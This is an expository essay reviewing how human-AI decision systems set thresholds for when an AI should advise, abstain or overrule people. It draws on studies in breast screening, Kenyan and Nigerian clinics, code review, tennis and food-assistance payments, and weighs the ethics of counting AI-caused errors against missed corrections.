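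harm rate = harm from wrong advice + share of right answers on which the AI is silent × how often silence spoils them.

If an AI stays silent on 20% of a doctor's right answers, and the silence leads the doctor to change one in 20 of those to a wrong answer, the doctor loses 1% of their right answers. That is already the full amount of harm allowed under a 1% cap, but a designer who assumed that silence was harmless would count none of it.

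The experiment also tested abstention under favorable conditions, because Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the patients' known diagnoses. They withheld 28 of 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. A real system has to guess which of its predictions are wrong, so it would let some misleading ones through and withhold more of the good ones that could have corrected a clinician.

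### Silence can change how people take later advice

Abstention may also affect how people respond to the advice an AI does give. In Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues' *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several poor ones. The AI advised one group on every decision and gave the other group no advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the series. The researchers then compared how often each group accepted advice on the last two decisions, when both received it.

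Among people who considered themselves skilled with money, 53% accepted the AI's advice if it had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, 68% accepted advice from the sometimes silent AI and 73% from the AI that always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of silence differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount. This difference depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how accurate their first answers were.

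The silence seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-described experts accepted advice. When these experts had first chosen a poor option, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence, 61% and 57%. Afterwards, acceptance was 67% with the sometimes silent AI and 41% with the one that always advised. If those rates held generally, an AI could stay silent on up to 38% of the experts' errors that it could have fixed and still correct as many as an AI that always advised.

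Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the effort of weighing advice, which these participants rated as lower when the AI was sometimes silent. But in their statistical model, the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Part of the difference might arise because the AI that always gave advice sometimes recommended switching from one good option to the other, where the other AI stayed silent. The researchers tested whether this extra disagreement had put people off and found no sign of it.

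All the advice in the experiment was right, so the results apply only to corrections. Experts who are more open to right advice might be just as open to wrong advice, in which case abstention would lead to more corrections but also more AI-induced errors. Abstention would improve the trade-off only if experts remained as resistant to wrong advice as before.

### Should people trust AI more?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

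The same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but the pattern matches the earlier review.

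These averages don't separate harm from correction, but they suggest that people often use advice badly. The 2024 analysis may help explain why. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. If people and the AI made errors independently, and the advice mattered only when exactly one of them was right, people would have chosen the right answer in 86% of those cases for birds but only 60% for reviews. Always following the AI would have given the right answer in 69% of those review cases.

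Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A general reluctance to follow advice could explain why people working with AI do worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperforms people. It could not explain why they do better than either alone on other tasks, because that requires some ability to tell good advice from bad.

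There is also evidence that people are reluctant to follow AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they doubted the AI. Showing people how often they are wrong may therefore increase corrections more than advertising the AI's accuracy.

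More trust in an AI does not always make decisions more accurate. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models people who count evidence twice when the AI's information overlaps with their own. It concludes that some undertrust can protect such people from a weak AI, and that designers should aim for the level of trust that makes decisions most accurate.

People in Agarwal and colleagues' study put in less effort when the AI was confident, so their best policy lets the AI decide those cases alone. People decide the uncertain cases after seeing the AI's prediction, but this help added almost nothing to accuracy once the AI was deciding the confident cases. The automated cases no longer depend on whether people follow the AI's advice, so every correction the AI can make takes effect, along with every error.

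## Where has the balance been set in practice, and with what results?

In most working systems, someone sets the balance by deciding how sure the AI must be before it speaks.

### Rare alerts in breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied an AI system from the company Vara at 12 screening sites. Radiologists chose whether to use it for each scan. At least one of the two radiologists used it for 260,739 women, and neither used it for another 201,079.

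The system tags the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal". It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist calls such a scan normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can change the assessment or keep it. The developers set the safety net's threshold using past German scans, so that about 1.5% of scans would exceed it.

| Stage | Women |
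|---|---|
| Scan exceeded the threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman was recalled | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

The alerts therefore led to 204 repaired judgments and 337 spoiled ones, in which a woman without a detected cancer was recalled. In some of these cases, the other radiologist may have flagged the scan anyway. The 337 are about 0.1% of the women who would otherwise not have been recalled, so the harm rate was very low. The correction rate is unknown, because nobody yet knows how many cancers the radiologists missed. Some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may have been right, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to check them after two to three years.

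Recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer 38% of the time, compared with 14.5% for all recalls in the AI group. A lower threshold might therefore find more cancers with an acceptable number of unnecessary recalls, although scans just above the current threshold presumably yielded fewer cancers than the average alert, and those just below it would yield fewer still.

The "normal" tag could cause the opposite error by leading a radiologist to dismiss a correct suspicion. Among scans that the AI rated normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. The tag might have led them to miss up to 16 cancers, but radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled women with these scans slightly more often than the control group did (1.2% against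 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that the tag made them complacent.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if the "normal" tag had been final, screening in the AI group would have missed those 20 cancers but avoided 1,885 recalls that found no cancer.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for which radiologists used the AI and on which scans. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Some apparent corrections may therefore have led to unnecessary treatment.

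Older software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms did worse, leading to more recalls and biopsies without improving cancer detection, according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. Even a well-chosen threshold may later need to change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 British sites, the threshold needed resetting because the new scans differed from the old ones.

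### Graded alerts and alert fatigue

AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, gives feedback far more often. The language model GPT-4o checks the notes as a clinician completes each part of a patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problems, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician still makes every decision.

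Penda set the alert thresholds itself by putting instructions and examples in the model's prompt. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that early versions gave too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. Asking for these details was reasonable, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

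Penda wanted to avoid alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts when there are too many of them. A lower alert threshold flags more errors, but the resulting fatigue can make people act on a smaller share of the alerts.

Suppose a clinician makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions.

| Threshold | Errors flagged | Right decisions flagged | Acts on alerts about errors | Acts on other alerts | Corrected | Spoiled |
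|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 300 | 30% | 5% | 24 | 15 |
| High | 50 | 50 | 60% | 10% | 30 | 5 |

In this invented example, the higher threshold produces more corrections and less harm, because the clinician pays more attention to each alert. The trade-off returns if the threshold rises so far that more corrections are lost to missing alerts than are gained from the extra attention.

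Penda's experience shows how much an AI tool's benefit depends on clinicians paying attention to its alerts. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult and ran the tool invisibly for the rest. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often not acting on them. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

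But a clinician can lower their rate of unresolved alerts by satisfying the AI even when it is wrong. The table shows how often independent physicians who read the records found an error in visits that ended with each colour.

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

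More than half of the diagnoses left in red had no error, according to the physicians, and about a fifth of those left in green did. For the choice of tests, the colour told clinicians nothing. Pressure to clear red alerts could therefore make clinicians abandon right decisions as well as wrong ones. (The physicians often disagreed with each other, so some of the overlap may come from their own mistakes.)

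In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are net changes, and Korom and colleagues did not count right decisions that became wrong after an alert. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had caused harm. But such reports probably miss many small errors.

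Two reviews reached different conclusions about the safety of an earlier version, which gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. Penda's own review of 100 cases found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that physicians who examined 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, a sample of 100 would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

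### Better records or better care?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later trial of whether the newer version of AI Consult improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and analysed results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

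An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, rating 92% as at least mostly safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The published counts imply that the panel judged clinicians' responses as follows.

| Clinician's response to the alert | Panel agreed with the response | Panel disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
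| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

The 214 rejected alerts probably include many missed corrections, and the 15 that clinicians followed against the panel's judgment may include sound decisions that the advice spoiled. Neither figure is an exact count of these outcomes, because the panel's judgment does not show whether the clinician's original plan was right. Still, the panel objected far more often to clinicians ignoring advice than to clinicians following it. Getting clinicians to act on the red alerts they already receive would probably do more good than adding new ones.

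People may also notice corrections more easily than AI-induced errors. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinician credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. But if the tool misleads a clinician, the clinician may also believe that it prevented an error.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared changes that improved care plans with changes that made them worse in a field test in Kano, Nigeria. In the test, 21 community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's feedback, and revised the plan if they wished. The model commented on every plan, with no threshold for when to comment. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without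 being told which was the revised one, so neither plan affected the patient's care.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. In the 448 cases with usable comparisons, physicians judged the original and revised plans equally harmful 51% of the time. The published estimates imply that the revised plan was less harmful in about 26% of cases and more harmful in about 23%, a difference that could be due to chance.

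Health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. After feedback, they ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who turned out not to need them, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. Yet in 95% of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care.

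The result also depended on who judged the plans. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians who read only the records chose the revised plan as less harmful much more often than the original, while the physicians who had examined those patients showed no clear preference. The academics may have been better at judging long-term risks, such as those from high blood pressure, but they could not know what the records left out. Korom and colleagues also relied on reviews of records to find gains in Nairobi, so those gains may partly reflect better notes.

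### A code reviewer that tries not to waste attention

OpenAI's automated code reviewer checks changes that programmers or AI agents propose to a program. It comments on possible bugs, and the programmer decides what to do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that OpenAI gave priority to precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) over recall (the share of real bugs that the AI reports). They argue that people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer should choose comments that maximise

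P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is worth making if the AI is more than 21% sure the bug is real. If catching the bug would save only 4 minutes, the comment isn't worth making however sure the AI is. The best threshold therefore depends on how serious the error is. Programmers can adjust it with written instructions, which can range from reporting only critical bugs to sharing every possible concern.

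When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses a lower threshold so that automated checks catch as many mistakes as possible, because false alarms during training don't use up a programmer's attention.

Programmers changed their code after 53% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This isn't a correction rate, because they may have made unnecessary changes or ignored correct comments. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer code changes now need follow-up bug fixes, but they give no figures. They also don't report how many bugs the reviewer missed or how often its comments led programmers to break working code.

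A high threshold makes reviews with no comments more common, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat such a review as a guarantee of safety. When the AI could read the whole codebase and run the program, it both found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

### Reviews that players request

In tennis, each player had two or three Hawk-Eye challenges per set and lost one only if the official was right. Almog and colleagues found that, for balls landing within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls.

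The researchers treated Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, so by definition it overturned no correct calls. But its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm, so it could occasionally overturn a correct call on a ball very close to the line.

Officials may have shifted from wrong "out" calls towards wrong "in" calls because wrong "out" calls were more awkward to correct. Correcting a wrong "in" call during a rally settles the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another dispute.

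Tennis officials did not become careless when players could challenge their calls using Hawk-Eye. Their overall error rate near the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, though this could be due to chance. Whether the change in their calls made review more valuable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If both kinds are equally harmful and corrections are free, the change justifies spending about 32% more on review than the officials' earlier calls would suggest. If a wrong "in" call that stands is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, the change makes review less valuable.

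### A simulation of food-assistance payments

From October 2027, US states that make too many errors in food-assistance payments will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated a system that could help states avoid this cost. After a caseworker decides what a household should receive, an AI would look for discrepancies in the file, and an experienced reviewer would check each one before the state paid.

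The payment errors in the simulation are real ones that state auditors found. The AI's performance is assumed:

- it flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file;
- 80% of its flags point to real errors;
- reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check, and each flag takes 5 minutes.

Together, the first and third assumptions give a correction rate of 64% for visible errors if reviewers check every flag. The AI cannot find errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

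A state must get its error rate below 6% to avoid the charge. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above that level (26 states and the District of Columbia), the AI's flags alone brought 19 below it. A statistical model that ranked cases by risk brought 25 below it, and the two methods together brought 26. Where both the risk model alone and the combination succeeded, the risk model alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination.

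In the simulation, a false flag wastes time but never leads a reviewer to change a correct payment, so the harm rate is zero by assumption. Of every 100 flags, 64 lead to corrections and 20 are false. If reviewers wrongly changed a quarter of the falsely flagged payments, they would introduce 5 errors. Corrections would still far outnumber new errors, but some households would receive the wrong amount because of the AI. Chohlas-Wood also notes that false flags could delay benefits or burden applicants with requests for documents.

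The simulation does not show where a state should set the threshold. When Chohlas-Wood raises the share of errors that the AI detects from 80% to 100%, the share of flags that are real stays at 80%. This change represents a better AI, because lowering the threshold on the same AI would normally make a larger share of its flags false.

### How the cases compare

| System | When the AI speaks, and who decides | Repaired | Spoiled | What the threshold achieved |
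|---|---|---|---|---|
| German breast screening | Radiologist calls a highly suspicious scan normal; developer set the threshold | 204 cancers found; number missed unknown | 337 recalls with no cancer found | High: alerts on under 1% of scans, with few needless recalls |
| Nairobi clinics | Alerts graded by severity; clinic network set the thresholds | Net result only: 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Not measured | Too low at first, then raised to limit alert fatigue |
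| Kano clinics | Every care plan, by the researchers' design | About 26% of plans less harmful | About 23% of plans more harmful | None: many changes, little net gain |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Expected benefit exceeds cost; OpenAI set the default and users can adjust it | Not measured; 53% of comments led to changes | Not measured | High: more comments worth reading, at the cost of some missed bugs |
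| Tennis | Player challenges a call, within a limit set by the rules | 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls | None, by definition | Few reviews: most errors near the line stood |
| Food-assistance simulation | AI finds a discrepancy; no threshold varied | 64% of visible errors, assumed | None, assumed | Not tested |

People acted on about half of the alerts in breast screening and about half of the code reviewer's comments. Both systems had high thresholds. In Kano, where the AI always commented, people followed only about a third of its recommendations. Alert fatigue could explain the difference, but so could the different tasks and people.

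An organisation could find the best threshold for its own staff by randomly withholding some alerts at each confidence level and comparing decisions made with and without them. If the lowest-confidence alerts did not improve decisions, the threshold would be too low. Penda has run the AI invisibly for some clinicians, which shows that a working clinic can record alerts without displaying them.

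## Should causing an error count for more than failing to correct one?

Choosing the most accurate threshold for overruling a person means counting an AI-induced error and a missed correction as equally bad. Many people think causing an error is worse, even when the consequences are the same. A hospital that agrees can set a weight, w, equal to the number of missed corrections it considers as bad as one AI-induced error.

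The AI should then overrule a person only when it is more than w times as likely to correct an error as to cause one. With two possible answers, and a person who is right with probability p, this means

overrule when the likelihood ratio exceeds w × p/(1 − p).

Put another way, the AI must judge the probability that the person is wrong to be greater than w/(1 + w). The table applies this rule to the AI with d = 1.5 and a person who is right 90% of the time.

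| Weight | How sure the AI must be | Harm rate | Correction rate | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.3% | 24% | +11.7 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.37% | 12% | +8.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.16% | 7% | +5.9 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.01% | 1% | +1.1 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 3 prevents about 11 AI-induced errors in every 1,000 cases, but it leaves about 16 more of the person's own errors uncorrected.

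The weight compares errors that have equal consequences. Sawant and Stensrud point out that a single weight on harm applies equally to small and large harms, so if one error does more damage than another, a hospital has to account for that separately.

### The weight implied by a harm cap

A hospital that sets a harm cap also sets a weight on causing an error relative to missing a correction, perhaps without realising it. This weight is the likelihood ratio at the cap, divided by p/(1 − p). For the AI and person in the table above, a 1% cap gives a likelihood ratio of 10.6 and a weight of 1.2. A 0.1% cap gives a weight of 3.7. An AI that reached a 5% cap would be applying a weight of 0.4, which treats causing an error as less than half as bad as missing a correction.

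The same cap implies different weights for different AI systems and people.

| Person's accuracy | AI | Weight implied by a 1% cap | Weight implied by a 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | d = 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 90% | d = 2.5 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 75% | d = 1.5 | 3.5 | 11 |

A hospital that keeps its 0.1% cap when it upgrades from an AI with d = 1.5 to one with d = 2.5 therefore triples the weight it puts on harm, although its values may not have changed. The implied weight eventually falls, to 2.1 at d = 5, because an AI that good would cause little harm even without a cap.

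If the hospital fixed the weight at 3 instead, the same upgrade would raise the harm rate from 0.16% to 0.5% and the correction rate from 7% to 47%. The better AI corrects more errors for each one it causes, so a fixed weight allows it to cause more errors.

### A case for testing the arguments

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a patient who dies because an AI overlooked an operable brain tumour that a human would probably have caught. Suppose Ana's doctor correctly diagnoses such a tumour, but the AI overrules the doctor and Ana dies without surgery. Ben's doctor misses a similar tumour, the AI does not correct the mistake, and Ben dies too.

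Suppose also that the AI's evidence looks the same for both patients, and is 20 times as likely when the doctor is wrong as when the doctor is right. If doctors are right 90% of the time, then among patients with this evidence there are 20 like Ben for every 9 like Ana. The AI can't tell them apart, so it must overrule the doctor for all 29 or for none.

With equal weights, the threshold is 9, so the AI overrules the doctors, and the 20 patients like Ben live while the 9 like Ana die. A weight of 3 raises the threshold to 27, so the AI leaves the doctors' answers alone, and the 9 live while the 20 die. Anyone arguing for a weight of 3 has to justify those 11 additional deaths.

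### "First, do no harm"

In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) interpret the medical principle "do no harm" as a weight above 1. On their reading, killing a patient who would have lived without treatment is worse than failing to give a treatment that would have saved a life.

An example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) supports counting an error caused for more than an error left uncorrected. Half of patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but the second kills some patients who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first.

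Any weight above 1 is enough to explain that preference, but with a weight of 3, the second treatment would need a survival rate of 90% to be as good as the first with 80%. It would then save 45% of patients and kill 5%, and 45 − 3 × 5 equals the 30% that the first treatment saves. Someone can prefer the harmless treatment when survival is equal and still refuse to give up 10 percentage points of survival for it. Similarly, preferring to spare Ana when the numbers are equal doesn't justify sparing 9 patients like her instead of 20 like Ben.

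The principle may not require a weight above 1. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that medical ethics often judges doctors by whether they took due care, given what they could know. A doctor can meet that standard by choosing either of two treatments with equal average results, even though each will harm some patients whom the other would have helped. Likewise, a hospital that overrules doctors when they are 69% likely to be wrong might be taking due care of all 29 patients. Sarvet and Stensrud endorse neither interpretation, but they warn that policies with unequal weights will in general lead to more deaths.

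### Does a missed correction harm the patient?

A hospital might argue that it harmed Ana but failed to help Ben. Whether this is right depends on what counts as harm. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Straitouri and colleagues adopt this account, citing work by the philosophers Joel Feinberg, Matthew Hanser and Justin Klocksiem.

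Ana would have lived if the AI had not overruled her doctor, so the AI harmed her. But Ben would have lived if the hospital had chosen a lower threshold, so the hospital's choice harmed him. The account treats the two patients differently only if we compare each action with a default action, as Richens and colleagues do. If the default is to leave the doctor's answer alone, only Ana is harmed.

Beckers and colleagues object that under this approach, the default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor takes the default action of following standard guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug, the doctor has still harmed the patient. Instead of a default action, they propose a default level of well-being. An action then harms someone only if it leaves them below that level and an alternative would have left them better off.

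This explains why failing to benefit someone sometimes counts as harm. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. By the same reasoning, Ben has a weak complaint if AI checks are a new extra. But if patients have come to rely on them, a missed correction can leave him below the default, in which case he has been harmed as Ana was. The argument for giving more weight to errors the AI causes may therefore weaken as AI review becomes normal.

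### Doing and allowing

Philosophers have long debated whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reviews the arguments. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who intends to do so, finds the boy already drowning, and watches. Most people see little moral difference between the two men. Frances Kamm gives a contrary case. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. If doing and allowing harm were equivalent, it would be permissible to turn the trolley, but it seems clear that the bystander must not.

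Kamm's case, like the two treatments with equal survival, supports a weight above 1 without showing how far above. Many people think the bystander may turn the trolley towards one person to save five, which suggests a weight below 5. Yet it seems wrong to drive over someone who is blocking the road to get five people to hospital in time, which suggests a weight above 5, or an absolute rule. These judgments do not give a hospital a single weight for comparing 9 deaths with 20.

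Warren Quinn argued that rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid, because people would not really own their bodies if others could harm them whenever the total benefit was large enough. Kamm adds that someone who is allowed to die loses only what they would have had with the other person's help. Similarly, Ben would have had a correct diagnosis only with the AI's help, while Ana had one without it.

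But Ana's diagnosis was itself a form of help from the hospital. Both patients came for a diagnosis, and the hospital owed each of them a competent one, so it is not like a stranger who declines to rescue Ben. People with special duties can be seriously at fault for what they allow, as parents are if they fail to feed their children.

Some defences of the distinction also fit people better than machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, but that arguments from the agent's point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. Fiona Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to the people who design and use machines depends partly on conventions that do not exist yet.

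The wording of a choice can also affect people's judgments. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose a plan that would certainly save 200 over a gamble. When the same plan was described as one in which 400 would die, only 22% chose it. A hospital board might likewise prefer a weight of 3 if told that it prevents 11 AI-induced errors, but reject it if told that it leaves 16 more errors uncorrected. Kamm replies that the distinction does not depend on such wording, since driving over the person in the road seems wrong even though all six people stand to lose their lives.

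### Two guns

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, give an example in which giving caused errors a weight of 2 leads to an absurd choice. Someone forced to play Russian roulette has a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that switching saves the player's life and a 5/42 chance that it kills a player who would have survived with the first gun. If causing a death counts more than 1.2 times as much as failing to prevent one, the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

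Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two antidotes to a snakebite. The current one fails for the 1/6 of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails for the 1/7 who have a different condition. The probabilities are the same as with the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the current one would have saved. They think a weight on harm could make sense here, though not for the guns, where survival is pure chance.

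Ana resembles the snakebite patients, because her doctor had already made the right diagnosis before the AI overruled it. The comparison is less clear when doctors see the AI's advice from the start. If a doctor's unaided answers vary from one occasion to the next, as the ear doctors' seem to have, some apparent harm is more like the chance outcome of a different gun.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend unequal weights. They prove that such preferences are consistent if they apply to everything that could have happened, including the outcomes of options not taken. They also apply the guns' probabilities to a judge's choice between releasing defendants and requiring cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of defendants and cause one for 12%. They argue that a judge could still reasonably prefer release,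 in order to avoid the harms of coercive state intervention.

This reply shows that a weight above 1 can be rational, but not that a hospital should adopt one. The bail example also has another explanation. Detention burdens everyone who can't pay, whether or not it changes their chance of arrest, so a judge could prefer release while counting caused and prevented arrests equally.

### The view before the scan

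The best argument for equal weights starts from the hospital's position before anyone knows which patients will be like Ana and which like Ben. If all 29 patients face the same risk, each has a 9 in 29 chance of having a doctor who is right and a 20 in 29 chance of having one who is wrong, so each is more likely to survive if the AI overrules the doctor. A weight of 3 protects the patients who turn out to be like Ana, but when the hospital decides, it lowers every patient's chance of surviving, including theirs.

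This argument fails if some patients can expect to be worse off with the AI. Suppose the AI's signal has d = 1.0 for one group of patients and d = 1.5 for the rest, but the hospital uses the most accurate threshold for d = 1.5 for everyone. The weaker group then gets about one fewer right answer per 1,000 cases than with no AI. These patients have a fair complaint, but if the hospital can set a separate threshold for them, that is a better remedy than giving AI-caused errors a higher weight for all patients.

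Giving more weight to caused errors also favours whichever answer comes first. Suppose the AI reads the scans before the doctors do, and the hospital must decide whether to replace its answers with theirs. For the same 29 patients, replacing the AI's answers would correct 9 errors and cause 20. Any weight of 1 or more favours keeping the AI's answers, so the 20 patients like Ben live. With a weight of 3, who dies therefore depends on whether the doctors or the AI read the scans first, even though the evidence is the same, whereas equal weights lead to the same decision in either order.

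A defender of unequal weights could reply that the order matters because it reflects who has authority over the decision. If doctors are in charge, overruling them takes away some of their control, and perhaps some of the patient's. Gelman and Mikhaeil mention a similar concern as a reason to prefer the status quo. But doctors lose that control whenever the AI overrules them, even when it is right. A hospital that cares about this loss should require stronger evidence for every intervention, as cricket does to preserve the umpire's role, instead of counting only the interventions that turn out badly.

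### Unequal weights are harder to test

With equal weights, only the net change in right answers matters, and a randomised trial can measure it. With unequal weights,

value of the AI = net change in right answers − (w − 1) × right answers spoiled.

A trial gives only a range for the last quantity. In the earlier example, where the AI produced 50 more right answers per 1,000 cases and spoiled between 40 and 80, the AI is worth using at any weight up to 1.6 and not worth using at any weight above 2.25. Between those weights, the trial can't show whether it is worth using.

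Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to an alternative policy. When they applied the method to an invasive heart test, the recommended rules varied substantially with both the weight and the comparison policy.

### Responsibility and trust

A hospital may feel more responsible for Ana's death because its AI replaced a right answer, whereas Ben's doctor made the original mistake. But the hospital also chose the threshold, and it could have known that, in cases like these, a weight of 3 would leave 20 errors uncorrected for every 9 avoided. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that failing to prevent something you could have prevented is very different from having nothing to do with it.

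A more practical reason for a weight above 1 is that AI-induced errors may reduce doctors' trust in the AI. Ana's doctor can see that the AI replaced a correct diagnosis, but Ben's doctor may never learn that the AI had evidence of a mistake. If visible errors make doctors stop using the AI, each one also prevents some future corrections. Suppose each AI-induced error prevents two later corrections. It then does as much damage as three missed corrections, so the right weight is 3 even for a hospital that considers all errors equally bad.

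With this argument, unlike the moral ones, a hospital could estimate the weight by tracking how much doctors use the AI after each kind of error. It would also have to count the trust lost through missed corrections. If every two missed corrections lead to one more being lost later, because doctors lose faith in an AI that overlooks obvious mistakes, the weight falls from 3 to 2. The threshold is then 18, and the AI overrules the doctors of all 29 patients.

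## Who should choose the balance?

In the example of the two brain tumours, the weight a hospital puts on AI-induced errors determines whether 9 patients like Ana or 20 patients like Ben survive. Ana and Ben have no say in that weight, and their doctors may have none either.

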